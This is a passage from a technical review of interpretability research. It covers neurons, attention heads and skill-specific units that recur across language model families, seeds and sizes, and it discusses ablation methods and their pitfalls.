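The power laws fit closely, with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but each has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only three to six points. A close fit to three points is weak evidence for any particular formula. No single pairing covers the full 50-fold range, and only the comparison of OPT with Qwen2.5 goes beyond 14 billion parameters. The similarity of the exponents across several pairings is stronger evidence.

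Dravid and colleagues use a stricter definition when they compare three families. They pair one model with each of the other two and keep a neuron in it only if it has a match in both. An OPT neuron, for example, must have a match in Pythia and another in Qwen2.5. The number of such neurons also grew as a power law with an exponent below 1, so the trend doesn't depend on neurons that only two families share. However, the Pythia and Qwen2.5 neurons don't have to match each other. If the OPT neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, the correlation between those two could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

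Allowing partners beyond the single most correlated neuron produced more matches but similar exponents. The researchers also varied the amount of text from a thousand to 100 million tokens for one pair of models with nearly 7 billion parameters. The set of matched neurons became more stable with more text, and they chose 10 million tokens to balance stability against computation. The matches came from many depths in the network, with no consistent pattern across sizes.

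Overlap in training data makes the agreement between families less surprising. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, the same collection that Dravid and colleagues used for matching, and Meta included parts of the Pile in the data for OPT. A family trained on very different text might share fewer neurons with these families. The study also does not compare two seeds of one model under the same matching rule, so it is unclear how many matches disappear because the family changes and how many would disappear after retraining the same model with a new seed.

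Dravid and colleagues also found exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 in several families of vision models, which they matched with diffusion models, which generate images. DINOv2, a family trained without labels, followed the trend, but the number of matches in its successor, DINOv3, did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal representations close to their statistics from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how neurons organize features, though they did not test it. A change in training method could therefore break the pattern in language models as well.

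### Larger models share more selective neurons

The capacity-allocation model also predicts that matched neurons become cleaner as models grow, while the rest remain mixtures. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues looked at what each neuron writes to the residual stream. They compared a neuron's output weights with the direction that raises the probability of each token in the vocabulary, using cosine similarity. If the neuron favours many tokens slightly, the similarities form an ordinary bell curve. If it strongly favours or suppresses a few tokens, the curve has long tails. Excess kurtosis measures this:

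$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where $s$ is the similarity to a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. The result is 0 for a bell curve and rises as the tails grow longer.

The average rose with model size for matched neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed close to zero for unmatched ones. This result supports the prediction, but the score covers only a neuron's direct effect on the next token. A neuron that responds selectively to legal documents and passes that information to later layers could still score near zero.

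For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of matched neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of unmatched neurons that passed fell. After seeing a neuron's top pictures, GPT-5.4 was also 79% accurate at predicting which of ten new pictures would activate the neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

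Matched neurons also became more specialized in subject matter. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages in the Pile that activated it most and sorted them into five categories. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all the text. For example, mathematics makes up 3.2% of the text, so it would score 2 if 6.4% of the passages were mathematical.

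In Pythia, the scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no comparable shift. Qwen2.5 gave similar results. These results fit the capacity-allocation model's prediction about rarer features.

This is somewhat encouraging for removing skills, because a neuron for a specialized subject is more likely to have a counterpart in another family if both models are large. But the "mathematics" category contains only one collection of automatically generated exercises, because the researchers put scientific papers in another category. A neuron could score highly by recognizing the format of an exercise without helping to solve it. The scores also describe populations of neurons, so they don't show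 whether most of the neurons for any particular skill are in the matched group.

### The JavaScript neuron

The most detailed example is a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. To choose it, Dravid and colleagues had a language model label the passages from the Pile that activated each matched neuron. Among the neurons labelled as JavaScript neurons, they took the one with the strongest activations. For comparison, they applied the same rule to the unmatched neurons in that layer.

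They then tested both neurons on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of it, or 16 million tokens. They ranked the functions by each neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, so a perfect filter would return exactly the JavaScript functions. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. These two shares are nearly the same here because the selected text and the JavaScript text are equal in size.

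In a second test, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Training text | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Functions chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
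| Functions chosen by the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

One matched neuron thus identifies JavaScript almost perfectly on a dataset that the researchers did not use to choose it. The perplexities are less striking, since training on random code already produces most of the improvement. The unmatched neuron is also more useful than you would expect from its F1, because it often selected PHP, whose somewhat similar syntax probably helped GPT-2 learn JavaScript.

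Comparing these two neurons may exaggerate how much matched and unmatched neurons differ in general. The matched neuron was the strongest candidate in the whole model, while the unmatched one had to come from the same layer. A fairer comparison would use many neurons of each kind, chosen from the same layers.

The experiment shows that the neuron responds selectively to JavaScript, but not that Pythia needs it to write JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used the neuron to choose training text for another model and did not ablate it. Pythia might write equally good JavaScript without it if other neurons carry the same information, or if the parts of the model that produce code do not use its output. Nandan and colleagues did ablate universal neurons in GPT-2, but they measured general prediction rather than particular skills. To test the JavaScript neuron, researchers could replace its activation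 on JavaScript with its usual value on Python and see whether Pythia's performance drops more on JavaScript than on other languages. They could then repeat the test on the matching neuron in OPT. If both models lost the same ability, the match would be useful for removing that ability.

### From a small model to a large one

Dravid and colleagues always paired models of similar size, so their results do not show whether neurons in a small model have matches in a much larger one. Their theory implies that a feature isolated in a small model should also be isolated in a larger one trained on similar data, so most matched neurons in Pythia-160M should have partners in Pythia-6.9B. The matching procedure could test this unchanged, because it does not require models to have equal numbers of neurons. Existing comparisons of small and large models have used weights or directions in the residual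 stream instead.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned to translate between the residual streams of a small and a large model from the same family. If $\mathbf{h}_A$ is the small model's residual stream at some layer and $\mathbf{h}_B$ is the large model's, the translation is

$$\mathbf{h}_B \approx \mathbf{h}_A P + \mathbf{b}$$

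with a learned matrix $P$ and vector $\mathbf{b}$. A second translation runs in the opposite direction. The researchers could then start a text in one model and finish it in the other. They measured the result by the loss on the next token, where lower is better:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
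| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predict text reasonably well, which means that much of the information is arranged similarly in both sizes. But none of them does better than the small model alone, and several do clearly worse. The match is close in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, where starting in the small model and finishing in the large one gives a loss 39% higher than that of the large model alone.

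How well a feature transfers depends on its type. Chen and colleagues took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and translated them to GPT-2 medium. They then separated the features that respond to a sentence's structure from those that respond to its meaning by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that responds to the last comma in a list is active in both sentences, while a feature for food is active only in the first.

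Structural features transferred fairly consistently, as measured by the correlation between their contributions to the next token in the two models. Features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. If neurons behave similarly, those involved in grammar may have more dependable counterparts in a larger model than those for particular subjects. The separation between structural and meaning features is rough because the rewritten sentences sometimes changed more than the content.

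Some features with the same general roles as Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons also survived translation. Two resemble the neuron that controls a model's certainty, and another makes an attention head attend to the first token. When Chen and colleagues removed this last feature's contribution to one head in GPT-2 medium, the head attended less to the first token, so the translated feature still had a causal role. Puzzlingly, it had the opposite effect elsewhere in the same model.

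Abilities can also transfer unevenly. Chen and colleagues built steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language, then translated them between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. The translated vectors worked about as well as the originals for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, likewise report that translated steering vectors from small models can guide larger ones. Steering vectors are directions that may be spread over many neurons, so these results do not identify which neurons to disable in the larger model. But they suggest that a researcher could sometimes translate a direction for a skill where no single neuron has a counterpart.

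Copying the weights themselves has been much less successful. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to move knowledge from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 40 layers with 13,824 neurons each, and the smaller has 32 layers with 11,008. The researchers selected layers and neurons from the larger model, some at random and some by importance, compressed their weights to fit and added them to the smaller model's weights. Every method seriously harmed the smaller model's performance. Before the transfer, it scored 44.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Several methods reduced its score to about 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and even the best method lowered it by 5.7 points.

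This is weak evidence against matching neurons, however. A neuron's weights are defined relative to the directions of its own model's residual stream, and those directions mean something different in another model. Copying the weights without translating them could damage the other model even if the neuron had a perfect counterpart there. The methods also added weights to neurons in the smaller model without first checking whether those neurons had similar roles.

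Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small network, using fewer than 100 examples, to translate the weights before adding them. The results improved, but not consistently. They also used the larger model's weights as a starting point for further training with 1,000 examples. The smaller model then scored 28.2% on GSM8K, which was higher than the 26.5% it reached from a random start but lower than the 29.3% it reached when the starting point came from its own weights. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) describes a later method that transfers layer outputs instead of weights between Llama 2 models. It aligns these outputs with the smaller model's representations before training, and it outperformed the weight-copying methods on four benchmarks.

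## Locating the same skills in many different models

Neuron matching starts with all of a model's neurons, whatever they do, and looks for their counterparts in other models. Researchers can also start from skills by choosing a set of tasks, running the same search for task-relevant units in several models, and comparing the results. This method doesn't pair units across models, so it compares how each model divides its skills.

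### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues compared an especially wide range of skills. Their six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families: Mistral and Qwen2.5, with two models each, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers borrowed four domains from neuroscience, which associates each with its own network of brain regions, and assembled 46 tasks made up of minimal pairs:

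| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) or "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 (3) or 130 − 129 (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck (floats) or an iron chain (sinks) dropped into water |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Someone who has just won (joyful) or lost (sad) a competition |

Nine of the formal tasks test arithmetic, four test logic, and seven involve reading code or handling lists of numbers. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both halves of a pair correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen2.5-72B met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo 2 on 35. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron and kept the top 0.1%.

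The neuron lists for two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Since the lists within a model are equally long, two lists share about 23% of their neurons if the tasks are from the same domain and about 6% if they are not. Two random lists would share about 0.1%, so even tasks as different as multiplication and judging emotions have far more neurons in common than expected by chance.

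Han and colleagues then tested each list on every other task, giving the listed neurons the activations that belonged to the other half of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average within a domain and by 2.5 points across domains:

| Domain of the listed neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
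|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. If each domain had equal weight, the loss within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. The ablation results are weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between its own tasks and other tasks is not statistically significant.

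The overall pattern holds in every model, with losses of 18.2 to 26.4 points within domains and 2.1 to 3.8 points across domains. These losses average 23.5 and 2.7 points, slightly different from the headline figures, probably because the models cover different tasks. On average, the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but only the language lists include many neurons from early layers.

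The separation is clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks within a domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks from different domains, but with the top 5% the ratio is only 1.4. Ablating more neurons also reduces performance more in other domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points in other domains.

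### Comparing patterns without matching neurons

To compare models, Han and colleagues made a table of overlaps for each one, with a row and a column for every task. They then asked whether the same pairs of tasks had high and low overlaps in each model. The following overlaps, in percent, are invented. The first number in each cell is for model X and the second for model Y:

| | Multiplication | Verb agreement | Noun agreement |
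|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 / 14 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Multiplication | | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Verb agreement | | | 15 / 18 |

Kendall's tau compares the order of these overlaps. Take any two cells and check whether the same one is larger in both models. If $C$ comparisons agree and $D$ disagree, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The six cells give 15 comparisons, 13 of which come out the same across the models. The two that differ are whether addition overlaps more with verb agreement or with noun agreement, and whether the two arithmetic tasks overlap more than the two grammar tasks. Tau is therefore (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73.

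Each overlap compares two lists from the same model, so tau would not change if we replaced all of model Y's neurons with others that have the same overlaps. A high tau therefore does not show that any neuron has a counterpart in the other model.

Across the 15 pairings of the six models, tau averaged 0.70, which means that two models put about 85% of comparisons in the same order. For the table of ablation effects, which records how much each task's neurons matter for every other task, tau averaged 0.59, or about 80% in the same order. Only two pairings are between models of the same family, and tau varied little from pairing to pairing, so models from different families also agree.

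Some of this agreement comes from the four domains. Suppose that two models both ranked every within-domain pair of tasks above every cross-domain pair, but otherwise ordered the overlaps at random. With 46 tasks, there are 290 within-domain pairs and 745 cross-domain pairs, so about 40% of all comparisons are between a within-domain pair and a cross-domain pair, and tau would be about 0.40. An average of 0.70 suggests that the models also agree on finer distinctions, such as which reasoning tasks are closest to one another.

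Han and colleagues do not report how well repeated searches of the same model agree, so it is unclear how close 0.70 is to the highest agreement the method could detect.

### What the shared prompts could explain

All six models received the same tasks, so the wording of the prompts could make the same tasks look related in every model. Physical tasks, for example, mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Such differences in wording could raise tau even if the models did not reason in similar ways.

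Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the grouping matches the four domains perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of the prompts' meaning, from a model that represents whole sentences as vectors, scored 0.39, and a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This effect of domain was much smaller after controlling for the meaning of whole sentences (a standardized coefficient of 0.14) than after controlling for individual words (0.38 to 0.47). The prompts' meaning therefore seems to explain part of the neuron overlap within domains, but not all of it.

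The researchers also ran all 46 tasks through the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). It answered both halves of a pair correctly 77% of the time in language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three kinds of reasoning. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both halves.

In GPT-2, only language separated from the other domains. Tasks from the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only marginally significant. So the prompts alone do not produce the full pattern in every model, and the reasoning domains may separate only once a model can do the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the other six models in size, age and training. A better test would compare reasoning tasks that a single model can do with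 ones it can't.

Neither test fully rules out an effect of the prompts' format. Seven of the nine physical tasks show two worked examples and ask for a label, and three of the social tasks do the same. This shared format might help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. To check, researchers could give the models the same physical question in several formats and see whether the same neurons still rank highest.

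### Skill neurons in RoBERTa and T5

Wang and colleagues' original search for skill neurons covered only RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated it in RoBERTa-base and in T5-base, which has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. They searched only T5's encoder because the method depends on activations at the soft-prompt tokens, which the decoder does not provide. Their eight datasets covered four kinds of task: recognizing paraphrases, judging film reviews, making ethical judgements, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

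Both models had a few neurons that predicted the answers nearly as well as the whole model did. To see whether these neurons were specific to a task, Ackermann and Ohmer ranked all the neurons in a layer by how well they predicted the answers in each dataset, then compared the rankings. In both models, rankings were similar for datasets of the same kind and less so for datasets of different kinds.

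Many T5 neurons are almost never active, so they rank low for every dataset. This makes all of T5's rankings look more alike, which complicates the comparison. In the ablation tests, setting the most predictive neurons to zero harmed both models much more than setting random neurons to zero, but many random neurons in T5 were already inactive, so removing them could hardly do any harm.

The two models differed on adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly, such as with typing errors or distracting phrases, to mislead a model. In T5, neuron rankings on three adversarial datasets correlated with rankings on the ordinary versions at 0.57 to 0.84, while in RoBERTa the correlations were all close to zero. Disabling the neurons that predicted answers on ordinary text harmed RoBERTa's performance on adversarial text no more than disabling random neurons did.

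Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that T5 may be more robust because it continues to use the same skill neurons. However, the adversarial examples were designed against RoBERTa and a related model, and RoBERTa's accuracy on them was below chance, so an ablation had little skill left to remove. Still, the results show that two models can both have skill neurons by the same definition but differ in how robust those neurons are to changes in the input.

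### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists often find the brain regions for a skill with a functional localizer, which compares two conditions, only one of which requires the skill. For language, they may compare a person's brain activity while reading sentences with activity while reading lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. It selected the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words, and found that ablating them harmed language more than ablating an equal number of other units (as described in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025). Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

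Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied the method to grammar. They used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Their units are residual-stream dimensions, not MLP neurons. They scored each unit by how strongly the size of its activation at the last token differed between grammatical (g) and ungrammatical (u) sentences:

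$$t = \frac{\overline{|a|}_{g} - \overline{|a|}_{u}}{\sqrt{s_{g}^{2}/n + s_{u}^{2}/n}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average sizes. The denominator depends on how much those sizes vary ($s_g^2$ and $s_u^2$) and on the number of sentences of each kind ($n$). A small difference can therefore score high if it is very consistent. The researchers kept the top 1% of units, or 860 units in Llama-3.2-3B.

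The search was fairly reproducible. For each phenomenon, searching two halves of the sentence pairs separately produced lists that shared between 63% and 95% of their units, averaged over the models. With randomly relabelled sentences, the lists shared about 1%, as expected by chance.

The effect of ablation differed much more between models. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the same phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. But the loss was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, with the other four models between 3.9 and 5.5. The phenomena with the most reproducible lists also did not tend to have the largest losses. Evidently, the same method can find stable lists in several models even when the listed units matter more in some models than in others.

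The lists for most grammatical phenomena shared few units. The exception was agreement, where the form of one word depends on another. Lists for different kinds of agreement (subject and verb, determiner and noun, or pronoun and the word it refers to) shared 15% to 23% of their units, while lists for agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. No unit in any model was on the lists for all 67 phenomena.

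However, some of the units shared by different kinds of agreement may respond to unexpected words in general, not only to agreement. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable but grammatical word, the units that responded to the change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

This finding affects how we should interpret the language domain in Han and colleagues' study. Five of its eight tasks test agreement, and a sixth tests singular and plural forms of invented words. The neurons that make language look like a separate domain may therefore mostly handle agreement and number. A wider range of grammatical tasks might split into several groups.

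In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits in five models, using five tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, and five that use language for other purposes, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but so did circuits for different tasks about form. If a single set of components handled all of grammar, we would expect more overlap among the circuits for form.

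The same circuits looked more alike when Hanna and colleagues tested what each could do. A circuit for one task about form usually performed other tasks about form better than reasoning or factual tasks. Circuits can therefore differ in most of their connections and still perform some of the same tasks. Language can look unified in a model or not, depending on whether researchers compare the circuits' parts or the tasks they can perform.

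### Reasoning about other people's minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlKhamissi and colleagues found no strong evidence of units for this skill, but used very few examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore created 1,400 new test items and searched for such units in 20 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. In one item, a man leaves his keys in a bowl, someone moves them while he is out, and the model must say where he will look first. A control item, such as a question about what an outdated bus timetable shows, has a similar structure but involves no one with a false belief.

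They used eight variants of the localizer to choose up to 1% of the residual-stream dimensions in each model, and set those dimensions to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of dimensions that had responded least to the contrast. They tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatic reasoning, which involves working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

On average across all models and localizers, ablating the selected units harmed both skills slightly more than ablating the control units did. In the paper's statistical model, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 relative to the intact model, but only 0.06 more than ablating the control units did. These figures are on a transformed accuracy scale, not in percentage points. Taken at face value, they mean that ablating the control units, which had barely responded to the difference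 between the items, caused about three quarters as much loss. For pragmatic reasoning, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.07.

Results also depended on the localizer. Ablating the selected units did clearly more damage than the controls for the localizers built around false beliefs and economic games, but not for the one built around a speaker's intentions, even though it seems closest to pragmatic reasoning. Ablation had no credible effect on general language tests, but the evidence was too uncertain to show that it harmed pragmatic reasoning more than language. In the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested further, the ability to track objects in a story fell about as much as theory of mind. The selected units may therefore help the model follow any story with changing facts.

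Social reasoning also had the smallest and least certain ablation effect in Han and colleagues' study. The two studies used different units, scores and models, so their agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one method explains the result. Theory of mind may depend on more widely spread units, or the tasks may combine several skills.

### Units that every task needs

Removing a skill is only useful if the model keeps its other skills. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, show how much models can differ in this respect. They searched seven models, with up to 20 billion parameters, for units that matter in seven tasks. Three tasks test knowledge of Chinese, US and Swiss law, and the others cover mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. The units include both MLP neurons and coordinates inside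 the attention layers.

Unlike Han and colleagues, they did not use minimal pairs. They scored each unit by how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ to an input $x$ would fall if its activation $h_i$ became zero, using a gradient to estimate the change:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A contrasting input would cancel out what stays the same throughout a task. Without one, a unit can score highly because the model needs it to produce any answer, so the formula could select many general-purpose units along with the specialized ones.

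Onami and colleagues kept the top 0.5% for each task and counted the units that appeared on all seven lists:

| Model | Units on each list | On all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
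| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

When a task's listed units were set to zero, the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS mostly lost only that task. In Qwen3, disabling the units for almost any task reduced performance on nearly all tasks to almost nothing. Llama and Olmo were in between, with units for mathematics that were specific to it, but disabling the units on most of their other lists affected every task.

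The researchers then removed the general-purpose units, which appeared on all seven lists, and disabled only the rest. In every model, disabling the remaining units on a list now mainly affected that list's own task. Without this step, someone might have wrongly concluded that Qwen3 has no separable skills, or that its legal neurons are unusually important.

The number of shared units poorly predicts how much damage disabling them can do. Qwen3-8B has only 316 shared units but lost the skill entirely, while Gemma-3-12B has more than four times as many and did not. A few of the shared units in Qwen3 may be indispensable. Researchers could test this by disabling only the shared units, and then an equal number of other units from the same list.

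The count also depends on which tasks are included. A unit that matters for six of the seven still counts as specific, and adding an eighth task might change the result. One failed search can reduce the count to zero, as may have happened in GPT-OSS. Its list of units for physical common sense barely overlapped with the others, and disabling those units raised accuracy from 11% to 23%, so the search had probably not found the units the model needed.

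The scores are another reason for caution. In Qwen3-8B, disabling random units raised accuracy on Swiss law from 14% to 44%, and several other scores rose similarly. The test of physical common sense offers two options, so a model that had lost the skill but still guessed should get about half the answers right. Several models scored zero, which suggests they had stopped giving usable answers. Some "task-specific" units might therefore control how the model responds to a certain format. That could also explain why the lists of units for the three legal tasks, all multiple-choice, overlapped considerably with those for medicine and physical common sense in several models.

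The units' locations varied more between models than between tasks. In the Gemma models, the units were mainly in the middle MLP layers. In Llama, they were concentrated in the parts of the attention layers that determine where each head attends, and in Qwen3 they were spread over all layers. Knowing where the legal units are in one family is therefore little help in finding them in another.

### Outlier units and zero ablation

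Most of these studies ablate units by setting them to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn against this because it can harm performance even if the units carry no relevant information.

This is a particular problem for localizers in the residual stream, where some dimensions have extreme values whatever the input. Suppose that an ordinary unit has an average activation of 0.6 on grammatical sentences and 0.5 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An outlier unit averages 301 and 300, with a standard deviation of 2. With 500 sentences of each kind, the ordinary unit has a $t$ score of about 3.2 and the outlier about 7.9, so the outlier is more likely to be selected. Setting the outlier to zero removes the difference of 1, which might carry information about grammar, but also removes a constant of 300 that later layers depend on.

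If that constant is important for predicting text, the model will lose its command of language, and the selected units will look like a language network. Comparing them with random units does not solve the problem, because a random selection may include few outliers. The studies differ in how well they guard against this:

| Study | Replacement for the activation | Comparison | Protection against the objection |
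|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Value from the other half of a minimal pair; also mean and zero in one model | Neurons selected for other tasks | Strong |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Zero; repeated with the mean | Random units | Moderate |
| Onami and colleagues | Zero | Random units and other tasks | Partial, once shared units are excluded |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Zero | Least responsive units | Weak |
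| Ackermann and Ohmer | Zero | Random neurons | Weak |

A neuron that stays constant within a minimal pair cannot affect Han and colleagues' main results, because swapping its activation changes nothing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' test with randomly relabelled sentences rules out units that rank highest regardless of grammar, but the outlier in the example would pass, because its small difference is real. Their repeat of the experiment with mean ablation protects better against this, because it leaves the constant part of the activation in place. Ablating the selected units still did more damage than ablating random ones.

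Once Onami and colleagues exclude the shared units, their results are harder to explain by outliers. Removing an outlier that the whole model depends on should harm every task, but removing the remaining units harmed mainly one. This argument is weaker for Tsvilodub and colleagues' results, because they could not show that their units affected pragmatic reasoning more than general language. The outlier objection does not apply to Ackermann and Ohmer's comparison of neuron rankings, which involves no ablation.

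Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with all three replacement values:

| Domain | Value from the other half of the pair | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The figures are percentage points lost on other tasks in the same domain. Tasks in other domains lost less with every replacement, so the separation between domains does not depend on the method. But losses within domains were much smaller with means or zeros, which mostly just remove information, than with activations from the other half of a pair, which favour the wrong answer. Someone who disables neurons to remove a skill does not supply misleading values for each question, so the last two columns better indicate what they would achieve. In this model, disabling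 the top 0.1% of neurons for one formal task would lower performance on other formal tasks by 6 to 8 points, far less than the 33 points in the main experiment.

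## Attention heads, circuits and neuron groups across seeds and sizes

Few single neurons have a close counterpart in a retrained model, but larger units might recur more reliably. A small model has only a few dozen attention heads, so it can divide its work among them in fewer ways than among its neurons. A circuit or a group of neurons can also keep its role while its members change. However, studies of larger units also usually apply a looser criterion for a match. Most studies of heads check only whether any head in the other model has the same role.

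### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

A head that directs 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. Trott ran the models on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and recorded the highest score of any head.

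In all four sizes, this maximum rose sharply between about 512 and 2,000 training steps. A single curve that depends only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, the rise came slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

The timing may be less exact than the 95% suggests. Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that form at step 600 in one seed and step 950 in another would seem to form together. Most of Trott's checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when the heads are absent or only just forming. Much of the variance is therefore the difference between checkpoints before and after the heads form, and any curve that rises at about the right time would capture it. The models also share a batch size and a training text, so another family's heads might form at a different time.

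The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. There was little consistency across sizes, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The findings about position, but not those about timing, depended on how Trott measured attention to the previous token. Trott examined only where the heads attend, so the experiment does not show that they contribute to predictions in the same way.

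### Heads that help to tell word senses apart

Working out which meaning of a word applies is a more skill-like role. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". They also measured how differently a model represents "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and how well such differences predict people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. These differences explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for the main Pythia-14M model and 52% for Pythia-410M.

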